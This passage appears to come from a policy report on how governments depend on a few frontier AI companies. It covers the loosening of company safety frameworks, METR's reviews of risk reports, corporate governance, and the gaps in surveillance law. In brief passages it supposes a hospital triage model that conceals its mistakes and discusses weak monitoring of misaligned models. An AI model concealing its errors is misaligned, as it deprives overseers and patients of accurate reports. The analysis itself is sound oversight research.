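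Microsoft said it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court, and had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the sanctioned official's disconnection. The two accounts are compatible, since the court could keep its service while one official lost his. It is unclear from them whether Microsoft or the court decided to disconnect him. Either way, an American sanction seems to have led to a foreign official losing his email at an institution that the United States has never joined.

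Khan could not have solved the problem by moving to Google, because the same sanctions apply to every American company. He needed a provider in another country, and for email there are plenty of good ones. But a government cut off from the best American models would have to choose between Chinese models and older or weaker ones.

### National models and open weights

The most ambitious remedy is to train a national model. Woodward and Rogoyski find that no country outside the United States and China is on a credible path to training a frontier model independently. The European Union plans four or five computing centres with about 100,000 chips each, while Colossus 2, a single site owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, has some 550,000. Europe would also import its chips. About 70% of the national AI projects that the think tank tracked have a foreign partner, usually an American one, so a country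 that builds its own data centre to avoid relying on an American cloud company may come to rely on an American chip company instead. A determined country can build something like last year's model, because reaching a fixed level of performance gets cheaper so quickly.

Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that running another developer's open-weight model on domestic machines costs tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, against $3 billion to $5 billion for a cluster of the size now used at the frontier. It still takes substantial equipment, since Kimi K3.1 Pro's files alone come to 1.56 terabytes, according to Souissi. But once a government has the files and the machines, no foreign government can switch the model off remotely.

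This remedy is vulnerable because the supply of new models could stop. The best open-weight models are Chinese, and Beijing could tell its companies to stop publishing them. Washington considered restricting Chinese open-weight models in the summer of 2026, and companies including Microsoft, Nvidia and Meta signed a statement defending open weights. According to Mozilla, Washington decided against a ban. Woodward and Rogoyski advise countries to keep their own copies of the models in case a later debate ends in a ban.

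A stored copy becomes outdated, though. If a country saved the best open-weight model in December 2026 and could get no successor, a year later it would be using a model about fifteen months behind the frontier. That would be tolerable for answering letters from taxpayers but much worse for defending a power grid against attackers with newer models. The country would also have no supplier to call when the model went wrong, so its own engineers would have to find and fix the fault. Many of the governments that most need this remedy have very few engineers who could do that.

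## Can a company's own commitments hold?

A ministry that can neither replace nor punish its AI supplier has to rely on the supplier's promises. According to premise 4 of the erosion argument, those promises then depend on the company's goodwill. This is truer of promises the company can change alone than of those it can change only with the agreement of a customer, a shareholder or a rival.

| Commitment | Who can change it | Who could detect a breach | Who could act on one |
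|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | The company's board | Staff, and reviewers the company lets in | Mainly the company, plus California under SB 53 |
| Usage policy | The company, or both sides if they negotiated it | The company, if it can see how customers use the model | The company, by suing or ending the service |
| Corporate structure | Directors and shareholders, within company law | Directors, trustees, and investors who read the filings | Trustees, some shareholders, sometimes a state attorney general |
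| Pledge between companies | Any company that leaves it | Evaluators, if every company admits them | The other companies, mostly by leaving too |

California's SB 53 requires a large developer to follow the safety framework it has published, and the state's attorney general can seek a penalty if it doesn't. But the company can revise the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. California could therefore penalise Anthropic for breaking its policy but not for replacing it with a weaker one. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, discuss company frameworks as a basis for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act, so a company that loosens its own framework may also loosen a legal duty.

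### Pressure from three sides

Some promises become harder for a company to keep once it is essential, because a government that uses a model for more of its work has more reason to resent any limit on its use. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department.

Investors want growth, and a promise to delay a model threatens it. Models more than six months old bring in less than a fifth of Anthropic's revenue. If Anthropic held back its next models for six months while its rivals kept releasing theirs, by the end it would have only models of that age to sell.

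Customers want the service to continue, sometimes for good reasons. Suppose a company discovers that a model hospitals use to sort emergency patients sometimes conceals its mistakes. The company has promised to withdraw unsafe models, but withdrawing this one immediately could also kill people. The more the hospitals depend on the model, the stronger the argument for keeping it running, so even a company that isn't greedy could break its promise.

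Dependence also weakens the punishment for a secret breach. Suppose a company could save $2 billion by skipping a safeguard, but would lose $10 billion of business if its customers found out. With a 30% chance of discovery, its expected loss is $3 billion, so it does better to keep its word. If half of that business came from customers who could not leave, the expected loss would fall to $1.5 billion, and the company would gain by skipping the safeguard. Better inspection could restore the incentive to comply. If it raised the chance of discovery to 50%, the expected loss would be $2.5 billion, more than the company would save.

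A company can avoid all this by changing the promise openly, and the two best-known safety frameworks have changed a good deal.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the second version, the company described the first as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. The main changes since then are these:

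| Version | Tightened | Loosened |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | New threshold for models that speed up AI research | Full tests every six months instead of three |
| 2.1, March 2025 | New threshold for helping state weapons programmes | No promise to design the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2, May 2025 | | Security standard no longer covers sophisticated insiders |
| 3.0, February 2026 | Regular risk reports, with outside review in some cases | No general promise to pause until safeguards are adequate |
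| 3.2, April 2026 | Anthropic's trustees can request outside review and must approve the reviewers | |
| 3.4, July 2026 | Anthropic must disclose when it redacts a report | Fewer staff see the full report, and the threshold for AI research is narrower |

Anthropic gives reasons for these changes, and some are good. It found that testing every three months pushed its teams to run tests often rather than improve them. But it had also just missed the deadline by three days, one of several lapses listed in its own history of the policy, all of which Anthropic (2026) judged to pose minimal risk. It said it left out insiders because few employees could steal a model and the main danger came from large numbers of ordinary users. That reasoning may be sound, but Anthropic made the change eight days before it first applied the security standard to a new model, so it narrowed a requirement just before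 having to meet it.

Version 3.0 made the largest change. The old policy had committed Anthropic to keeping its own risks acceptable, with a narrow exception in case a rival ignored the same dangers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) explains the change as a response to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused while careless ones carried on, the careless ones would set the pace and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research. Firstpost reported that Anthropic also told Business Insider it had acted because of "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Anthropic kept a list of safety goals but described them as "not hard commitments".

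In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word, and asks why any other company should make a promise that Anthropic could not keep. Anthropic can reply that it always called the policy a living document and changed it by the proper procedure. In a footnote to the second version, it had also warned that it might lower its required safeguards if another frontier developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, in which case it would acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Version 3.0 went further by dropping the general promise instead of keeping it with an exception. A promise offers little protection if the company can revise it when it becomes hard to keep. Anthropic made its change before that point, though, writing that the race it feared had not yet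 arisen.

In version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve what it calls a "highly capable" model, roughly one that could replace all of its researchers or double the pace of AI progress. The first is when Anthropic has such a model and no competitor is close. It would then delay until it either has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained or loses its lead. The second is when every competitor with such a model can make that argument, in which case Anthropic promises to match their safeguards. Neither promise covers a close race in which one company is careless. Anthropic says only that it would strongly consider pausing in that case, so the competition that makes it replaceable as a supplier also releases it from its promise. This may be the most likely case, since the leading companies are within a few months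 of each other.

Anthropic also decides whether a model is highly capable. Version 3.1 gives an example in which normal progress multiplies the effective computing behind models by 9 in a year, so doubling the pace would multiply it by 81. If progress without AI's help would have slowed to a factor of 3, and AI's help kept it at 9, AI would have doubled the pace. Under the July revision, the threshold would still not be crossed, because overall progress would not have sped up. Anthropic reasons that a steady trend may well stay steady.

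### OpenAI's framework

In April 2025, OpenAI revised its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, to say that it could relax its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the decision, and judge that it was not meaningfully adding to the danger.

The same revision made AI's ability to improve itself a separate risk category and required written reports on safeguards as well as capabilities. It dropped persuasion from the categories OpenAI tracks, on the grounds that other policies would handle it better.

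Under the 2025 version, OpenAI would halt development of a model at the "Critical" level until it had specified adequate safeguards for that level. It later released GPT-6 Astra although it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" in cybersecurity. The release was compatible with the 2025 promise only if OpenAI had already specified those safeguards, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that condition.

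### The limits Anthropic kept

Anthropic published version 3.0, which dropped a promise under pressure from competitors, on February 24, 2026. The same day, Hegseth gave the company three days to drop its last two limits on military use, which covered surveillance and autonomous weapons. Anthropic had already given up most of its restrictions, but it kept these two despite the US government's threat.

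Anthropic's case supports the view that an essential company can afford to refuse the government. Its Pentagon agreement was worth up to $200 million, a little over two days of its revenue in the first half of 2026. The threatened blacklisting could have cost far more, but the company still had thousands of other customers, and government agencies soon wanted its newest model.

However, the Pentagon's dependence on Anthropic did not stop the Pentagon from replacing it. It helped that Anthropic did not depend on the Pentagon. A company with many customers can defy one of them, but a better rival model threatens its business with all of them. The same independence would help a company refuse a reasonable demand, such as one from a safety inspector.

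A company can keep a limit in a contract without being able to enforce it. The commercial version of Claude has software that detects harmful activity and can sometimes intervene. In the national security version, that software only records risk scores, which Anthropic cannot see. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the military usage policy was "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not enforce it technologically and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

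If the Pentagon had broken a limit, Anthropic might have learned of it only from a journalist or a whistleblower. Suing over a classified operation would have been difficult without classified evidence. Training Claude to refuse would enforce a limit better, but the D.C. Circuit counted trained restrictions among the reasons the Pentagon could exclude the company.

The contractual limits still seem to have mattered. Officials spent three months negotiating over them, which they would hardly have done if they had planned to ignore them.

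### Who checks the risk reports?

Anthropic's risk reports are the main public evidence of whether its safeguards work. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post for security specialists, summarises the second report. In it, Anthropic raised its risk estimate for misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers meant to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier, so a company can break a promise without noticing, even when it wants to keep it.

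METR, the evaluator that investigated the Hugging Face attack, examined the report's section on misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, which is worrying because the models keep getting more capable.

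They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, which counts in its favour. However, the reviewers had relied solely on the company's internal report. METR got much more access for its next assessment, but the public saw less of the evidence. METR disclosed in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

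METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Outsiders can read about this disagreement but can't judge much of the evidence behind it.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. The October review suggests that METR is willing to criticise Anthropic anyway. It does not resolve the problem of authority, because Anthropic can still end METR's access, which a bank cannot do to its government examiners.

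### The trust and the shareholders

A company's legal structure is harder to change than a policy. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its share prospectus, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. The company's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

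Directors have wide discretion over that balance. Delaware law protects their decision if it is informed and disinterested, unless no person of sound judgement would approve it. The public cannot sue over the balance, but shareholders can if they own 2% of the company or, once it is listed, shares worth $2 million. At a valuation of $1.75 trillion, 2% would be $35 billion, so listing the company gave many more people the right to sue. Some of them might argue that the directors cared too little about profit.

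The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in Anthropic, generally elects and removes a majority of the board. A special share gives the company's seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside investors therefore cannot take control by buying shares, though they can make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money by selling them. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the public benefit duty might lead some investors to value the stock less.

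The founders limit the trust more directly. Mowshowitz (2026) concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they and the employees can together overrule it. He also thinks the prospectus plays down Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

The trust has little say over individual models. Under version 3.1 of the scaling policy, the chief executive and the official responsible for the policy decide whether a model's risks are acceptable. They need the trustees' approval only if the decision relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are dangerous too. Otherwise, trustees who object to a model can ask for an outside review or take the drastic step of replacing directors.

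OpenAI's experience shows how hard such a power can be to use. After its nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, a staff revolt brought him back within five days. Since a restructuring in 2025, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation has appointed the business's directors. Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that these directors would consider only the mission, not profit, on safety matters. She can therefore act on a breach if she learns of one.

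### Limits agreed between companies

Employees often learn of a breach first. Axios reported in November 2026 that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back.

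Neither company wants to slow down alone. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to pace its progress and for each company to give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Anthropic immediately committed to giving evaluators that access. By Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, it will pace its progress only if the whole industry does.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on evolving limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

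Their suggested yardstick, from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities r₁ to rₘ, then

perplexity = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₘ)^(−1/m)

Suppose the probabilities for four words are 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/256, so the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely words each time. A better predictor has a lower perplexity.

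Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also warned that a perplexity limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful results. This could make a model much better at breaking into computers without making it better at predicting text, so its developer could stay within the limit while the model became more dangerous.

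Even with a better measure, each company would want to know that its rivals were not secretly exceeding the limit, and the models that matter most are the ones nobody outside the company that built them has seen. Six companies have agreed to hire outside auditors, but the auditors could check such a limit only if the companies let them test unreleased models.

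## What does dependence mean for privacy and civil liberties?

Reliance on a few AI companies could harm people's privacy in three ways. A government could use a company's models to watch people. One of the two limits Anthropic kept in its dispute with the Pentagon ruled out mass surveillance of Americans. A company could also misuse what it learns from serving nearly everyone. Finally, a government and a company could come to need each other so much that neither would object to what the other did.

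### How a government could watch everyone

A government can learn where a phone's owner goes without breaking into the phone. Apps record its location, data brokers collect the records, and agencies buy them. Two campaign groups, the American Civil Liberties Union and the Center for Democracy and Technology, described this trade in *Unopposed Motion of the American Civil Liberties Union* (2026), a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. One company, X-Mode, paid developers to put its code in their apps, including a weather app and Muslim prayer and dating apps, and sold the location data to US military customers. The Defense Intelligence Agency, part of the Pentagon, acknowledged in 2021 that it had been buying location data from American phones for two and a half years. Its staff needed only the agency's own approval to search that data. Other parts of the Pentagon have bought records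 that can reveal which websites a person visits.

Phone location records often come without names, but an analyst can usually identify a phone's owner by looking up who lives where the phone is at night, checking where it is during the working day, and then searching for the owner's social media posts. This might take an afternoon for one suspect. No agency had enough analysts to do it for a whole city, but a model can repeat the same steps for every phone in the dataset. Fortune's *OpenAI's Pentagon deal raises new questions about AI and mass surveillance* (2026) reports that experts have long warned about what advanced AI can do with scattered pieces of data that are individually harmless.

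Suppose an agency receives one page of text a month about each of 300 million residents. People reading 100 pages an hour would need 3 million hours to read it all. A full-time employee works about 160 hours a month, so the agency would need 18,750 readers, roughly half as many people as the FBI employs. At $100,000 a year each, they would cost about $156 million a month.

AI companies charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. If a model reads i tokens and writes o tokens for each of n pages, and the prices per million tokens are a for reading and b for writing, then

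cost = n × (i × a + o × b) / 1,000,000

In late 2025 Anthropic priced its small model Claude Haiku 4.5 at $1 per million tokens read and $5 per million written. If each page and its instructions came to 1,000 tokens and the model wrote a 100-token note, the agency would pay $0.0015 a page, or $450,000 a month. That is about 1/350 of what the human readers would cost. A model twenty times as expensive would cost $9 million a month.

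The readers would also have been a safeguard, because some of the 18,750 would probably have objected, and one might have gone to a journalist. A handful of engineers could run the model, which would leave far fewer people in a position to object.

A government that can read people's communications cheaply may still be bad at catching criminals. Suppose 3,000 of a country's 300 million residents are planning violence, and a model correctly flags 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every thousand other people. It would flag 2,700 dangerous people and about 300,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of those flagged would be dangerous. The police could not investigate them all properly, and some innocent people would suffer. According to the ACLU and CDT, US police have wrongly arrested at least 12 people after relying on mistaken facial recognition matches.

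The same system would be much better at finding people who went to a protest or dislike a policy, because there are many of them and they don't hide. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that it might be "frighteningly plausible" to generate a complete list of people who disagree with the government.

US agencies already use AI for parts of this work. Customs and Border Protection analyses drivers' travel patterns and flags "suspicious" vehicles for agents to stop and search. The State Department reviews social media for alleged terrorist sympathies. Neither example involves an agency using a frontier model to read about everyone. The ACLU and CDT acknowledge that the public knows relatively little about how the government now uses AI.

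### The gap in the law

The Fourth Amendment protects Americans from unreasonable searches, and police usually need a warrant to search a home or phone. But in two 1970s cases, about bank records and dialled phone numbers, the Supreme Court held that this protection does not cover some records people share with a company. Lawyers call this the third-party doctrine.

The Court limited the doctrine in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), holding that the police needed a warrant to demand seven days of a person's location records from a phone company. Like the data that brokers sell, such records are cheap to compile, exist for nearly everyone, and let the police see where a person was before the police suspected anything.

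However, the police in *Carpenter* had demanded the records, and the Defense Intelligence Agency says the decision was "narrow" and does not address purchases. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has suggested that a broker may be able to consent to a sale on its own. Congress has not filled the gap. The Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts what the government can demand from communications and computing services, but it doesn't cover data brokers. An agency that would need a warrant to demand records of someone's movements over a week may therefore be able to buy similar records without one.

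The government's best defence of these purchases is that anyone can make them, and it would be odd to bar an American intelligence agency from buying a dataset that an advertiser or a foreign spy can buy. But the government can arrest people or put them on a watchlist, which an advertiser can't do. The intelligence office has conceded that the government would never have been allowed to make billions of people carry tracking devices.

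Agencies also get Americans' messages under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), which lets them require US communications and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad. There were an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). Any American who writes to a target may have messages in the database, and the FBI can search it for that person's messages without a warrant. A federal appeals court in 2019 and a trial judge in December 2024 supported the argument that the Constitution requires a warrant, but the special court that supervises the programme has rejected it, according to Brookings' *A key intelligence law expires in April*.

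Section 702 expired on June 12, 2026, after the House failed to extend it, but the surveillance continues. The special court had already approved another year of collection, and that approval remains valid after the law expires (EPIC, *FISA Section 702 Almost Certain to Expire After House Votes Against Extension*, 2026). *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reports that collection can go on until March 17, 2027. Senior Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress meets, while Senator Ron Wyden and other privacy advocates are holding out for major reforms, including a warrant requirement.

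The FBI's searches for Americans fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025, which suggests that tighter rules can work. But AI could make that count less informative if one request to a model replaced hundreds of separate searches. A warrant requirement would not cover data that agencies buy. On November 12, the digital rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and more than 25 other organisations asked Congress to require warrants and to stop agencies from buying data to avoid needing one.

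### What the suppliers agreed to

An "any lawful use" clause permits everything this gap does. An agency could buy location data for every phone in Chicago and ask a model to name everyone who attends a particular mosque. Officials would still have to respect freedom of religion and speech, but the people on the list would probably never learn they were on it, so they would find it hard to sue.

| Terms | Surveillance of Americans | Purchased data |
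|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | Allowed where the law allows it | Allowed unless a law forbids it |
| Anthropic's policy for military users | No mass surveillance | Covered if the use amounts to mass surveillance |
| OpenAI's contract, February 28, 2026 | No "unconstrained monitoring" of private information | Not mentioned |
| OpenAI's amendment, March 2, 2026 | No intentional domestic surveillance | Deliberate tracking with it is forbidden |

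Amodei told the Pentagon that AI changes what surveillance can do "in ways that existing law was not written to address", according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. He also thought Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic's limit on surveillance was fairly narrow, covering only Americans and allowing the military to analyse foreign intelligence. The ACLU and CDT cite press reports suggesting that Anthropic did not object to its models being used on information collected under FISA, which may include Americans' messages.

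OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its system "for all lawful purposes" and listed the surveillance laws the Pentagon would follow. After widespread criticism, it published two further clauses in an update to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. The first prohibits "intentionally" using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The second states that the Pentagon understands this to rule out deliberate tracking, including with personal data bought from companies. Sam Altman conceded that the original deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) reported that the two sides had not yet formally signed the revision as of March 3.

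The amendment could be stricter than Anthropic's limit, because it forbids deliberately tracking even one American, but it could also do very little. The first clause begins "consistent with applicable laws", so a government lawyer could argue that it forbids only what the law already forbids. The word "intentionally" is another weakness. The ACLU and CDT describe agencies that bought or intercepted huge datasets in search of foreigners, knew that Americans' data would be mixed in, and treated its collection as unintentional. This excuse would be harder to use once an analyst had asked the model to track a particular American.

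OpenAI also says that its contract refers to surveillance laws and policies as they stand today, so that the limits still apply if the government later loosens those rules. This protects against future changes, but it doesn't restrict surveillance that the law already allows.

According to OpenAI, the Pentagon also affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use the company's services without a new agreement. This may be the most useful part of the deal, since the NSA and the Defense Intelligence Agency are known to buy Americans' data. But neither clause that OpenAI published includes this promise. The Intercept (2026) described the company's messages that week as muddled and said they raised more questions about what OpenAI would do for the government.

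OpenAI says it could terminate its contract with the Pentagon if the Pentagon broke the terms. That threat is most credible when the Pentagon can manage without OpenAI. A company that cut off an army during a war would face enormous pressure to resume service, and perhaps an order under the Defense Production Act.

### What a company learns from its users

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, marriages and debts. A company that kept these conversations would know things about its users that a data broker could only guess at.

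How long a company keeps users' conversations can change. In 2025 Anthropic extended the period from 30 days to up to five years for consumers who agreed to let it train models on their conversations. A court can also overrule a company's policy. In May 2025, in a copyright case brought by the New York Times, a federal judge ordered OpenAI to preserve conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including ones users had deleted themselves. OpenAI's users were not parties to the case, but the order applied to their new conversations until late September. Businesses and universities on certain contracts were exempt, so the loss of privacy fell on ordinary users, who could not negotiate with OpenAI as large customers could.

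AI companies have good reasons to keep some records. If OpenAI or Anthropic deleted every conversation immediately, it would struggle to catch a customer who was using its models to plan an attack. Both companies say that by default they do not train models on business customers' data. But once a record exists, the police can get a warrant for it, and a divorce lawyer can ask a judge for it.

A company cannot hand over data it doesn't have. When a grand jury demanded records about an account on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, in October 2026, Signal could supply only the dates the account was created and last connected. AI companies cannot easily do the same, because a model normally has to process the unencrypted text of a message to answer it. They can delete the conversation soon afterwards or, as Apple has tried to do, run the model on machines designed to prevent staff from seeing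 the data.

Foreigners have less protection than Americans. If AI companies count as communications or cloud providers under Section 702, as seems likely, US agencies could demand a foreign target's conversations with Claude or ChatGPT. The warrant requirement that privacy groups want would protect only Americans. A European hospital that relies on an American model has reason to consider this, even if it trusts the company.

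People who dislike this can stop using a chatbot at home, but not always at school or at work. A school, an employer or a government office often chooses the AI company, and the people whose information goes into the model have no say. Marciniak thinks the risk to people's rights is greatest when the service matters to economic or social life, the provider is hard to replace, its decisions are opaque, and nobody can get them effectively reviewed. A benefits office that requires claimants to explain their circumstances to an AI model could easily meet all four conditions.

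Even when AI companies compete, a person can find it hard to avoid one they distrust. Suppose three companies each supply a third of all institutions, and a person deals with six that chose their suppliers independently: a school, an employer, a bank, a doctor, an insurer and a tax office. The chance that a particular company supplies none of them is (2/3)⁶, or about 9%. A person who distrusted that company would probably have to give it information anyway, even though every institution could switch to a rival.

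European law deals with part of this problem. Under the EU's data protection rules, consent counts only if a person can freely refuse, so employers and public authorities usually need another legal basis for using people's data. The EU's AI Act also requires certain users of high-risk systems to assess the effect on fundamental rights. But Marciniak points out that an employer that depends on a proprietary system may be unable to inspect it, and would then have to base its assessment largely on the supplier's word.

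### When neither side objects

Governments are supposed to stop companies from abusing personal data, and companies sometimes stop governments from abusing it by refusing to hand it over or by going to court. Both checks could weaken if governments and companies depended on each other. Suppose a privacy regulator finds that an AI company has kept conversations it promised to delete. An intelligence agency that obtains those conversations with court orders might ask the regulator to be lenient, because it would lose a source if the company deleted them. The company might hesitate to fight a doubtful court order if it was waiting for the same government to approve a contract or a power plant.

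Phone companies provide a worrying precedent. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, they helped the NSA intercept Americans' communications without warrants, and customers sued them. In 2008 Congress passed a law that protected the companies from those lawsuits and created Section 702. Separately, the government collected records of nearly every American phone call for years under court orders, on the theory that all of the records were "relevant" to terrorism investigations. In 2013 the special surveillance court noted that no phone company had challenged any of these orders.

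There are possible explanations other than dependence. Congress may have thought it unfair to punish companies that had relied on the government's assurance that the interceptions were legal. The phone companies may have believed the orders were valid, and secrecy rules stopped them from asking their customers.

Other companies have resisted government access to their customers' data. In 2016 Apple refused to help the FBI unlock a dead gunman's iPhone, which the FBI eventually unlocked without Apple's help. After the press reported in 2013 that the NSA had intercepted data moving between Google's and Yahoo's data centres, both companies encrypted those connections. All three companies earned most of their money from private customers, many of them foreign, who might have left if the companies had not resisted. An AI company that depends on government contracts lacks this commercial reason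 to resist.

### Should a company be able to refuse?

One argument against letting a company veto government uses of its AI is that the company isn't accountable to the public. Voters can remove a president and Congress can question a defence secretary under oath, but nobody elected Amodei, and nobody can appeal to a court on the grounds that Anthropic defines mass surveillance too broadly. An AI company may also know less than the officials it refuses, because they have seen the classified intelligence. If suppliers set the limits, what the government may do depends on which company won the contract. People who admire Anthropic's refusal might like it less if another company's owner refused to let officials use its model to investigate a violent group that the owner supported.

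Supporters of a right to refuse reply that Anthropic only declined to supply one tool and never stopped the government from watching anyone. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute and two other groups go further in their *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026), arguing that Claude's safeguards express its makers' values and that the First Amendment therefore protects those safeguards. This is mainly an argument against punishing a company for refusing, and it doesn't establish that the company drew its limits in the right place.

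The ACLU and CDT make the stronger case for relying on refusals, at least for now. They argue that "lawful" is a weak limit because the executive branch often decides in secret what it means. Government lawyers secretly approved the warrantless interceptions after 2001, and the public saw their reasoning only years later. People who suspect the government is watching them can rarely prove it, so courts throw out their cases. When they do have evidence, the government can argue that a trial would reveal state secrets. Voters and judges cannot correct a policy they don't know about, and a supplier is one of the few outsiders who may know enough to object.

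The dispute depends largely on how easily the government can replace the company. If rivals offer equally good models, officials can buy from one of them, so the company's refusal does little harm to democracy but also gives citizens little protection. If the government depends on the company because no other model will do, a refusal could protect millions of people, but the company would then be deciding a question that belongs to Congress.

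Anthropic's refusal could not have prevented surveillance for long, because the Pentagon replaced Claude within about seven months. But the refusal drew front-page coverage to a gap in the law. OpenAI tightened its contract within days, and senators introduced several bills.

### Laws that would make refusal unnecessary

The U.S. Senate's *AI Guardrails Act of 2026* (2026), a bill from Senator Elissa Slotkin, would forbid the Pentagon to use AI to monitor, track, profile or target people in the United States without an "individualized, articulable legal basis". The ban would apply wherever the data came from, so the Pentagon could not get around it by buying data. The Pentagon also could not use AI solely to monitor activities that the First Amendment protects. The defence secretary could waive the bill's limits on autonomous weapons but not those on surveillance.

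The bill would probably stop the Pentagon from reading a page a month about everyone, because it could not have a separate reason to suspect each of 300 million people. But an "articulable legal basis" is a weaker requirement than a warrant, and no judge would have to approve it. The bill also covers only the Pentagon, so the FBI, Immigration and Customs Enforcement and other agencies that buy Americans' data could carry on as before.

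Two other Senate bills would also ban the Pentagon from using AI for mass surveillance of Americans. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced one (Office of Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill*, 2026). The other, from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would add civil liberties assessments for riskier uses of AI (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Ranking Members Coons, Reed introduce bill to require human safeguards*, 2026).

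In June the Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed bill into its draft of the annual defence bill, with Republican support. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) reported that the draft would ban using AI to monitor, track, profile or target individuals in the United States. But the draft was less specific about domestic surveillance than the other Democratic proposals, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). In mid-November, House and Senate negotiators were still working on the defence bill, and some members want to attach the renewal of Section 702 to it.

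To replace a company's refusal, a law would have to require a warrant whenever an agency buys data that it would need a warrant to demand. The House passed a similar bill in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it. The law would also have to cover every agency and limit what agencies do with data they already hold, because they can use a model to find things in old records that nobody was looking for when the records were collected.

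Someone outside the agency would also need to be able to check compliance. Agencies could log what they ask models to do with Americans' data, and a court or an inspector with the right clearance could read the log. An AI company could then accept an "any lawful use" clause with fewer ethical concerns, because judges and inspectors would enforce the limit on mass surveillance, whichever company held the contract.

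## Which arrangements would keep an essential AI company governable?

A warrant requirement would limit what officials do with a model, but it would not help them punish or replace the company that supplies it. Some proposals that would help reduce the harm from interrupting a service, some shorten the wait for a replacement, and some give officials more information about what the company is doing. A few would also make it harder for the state to abuse AI, but several would make it easier.

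### Buying from more than one company

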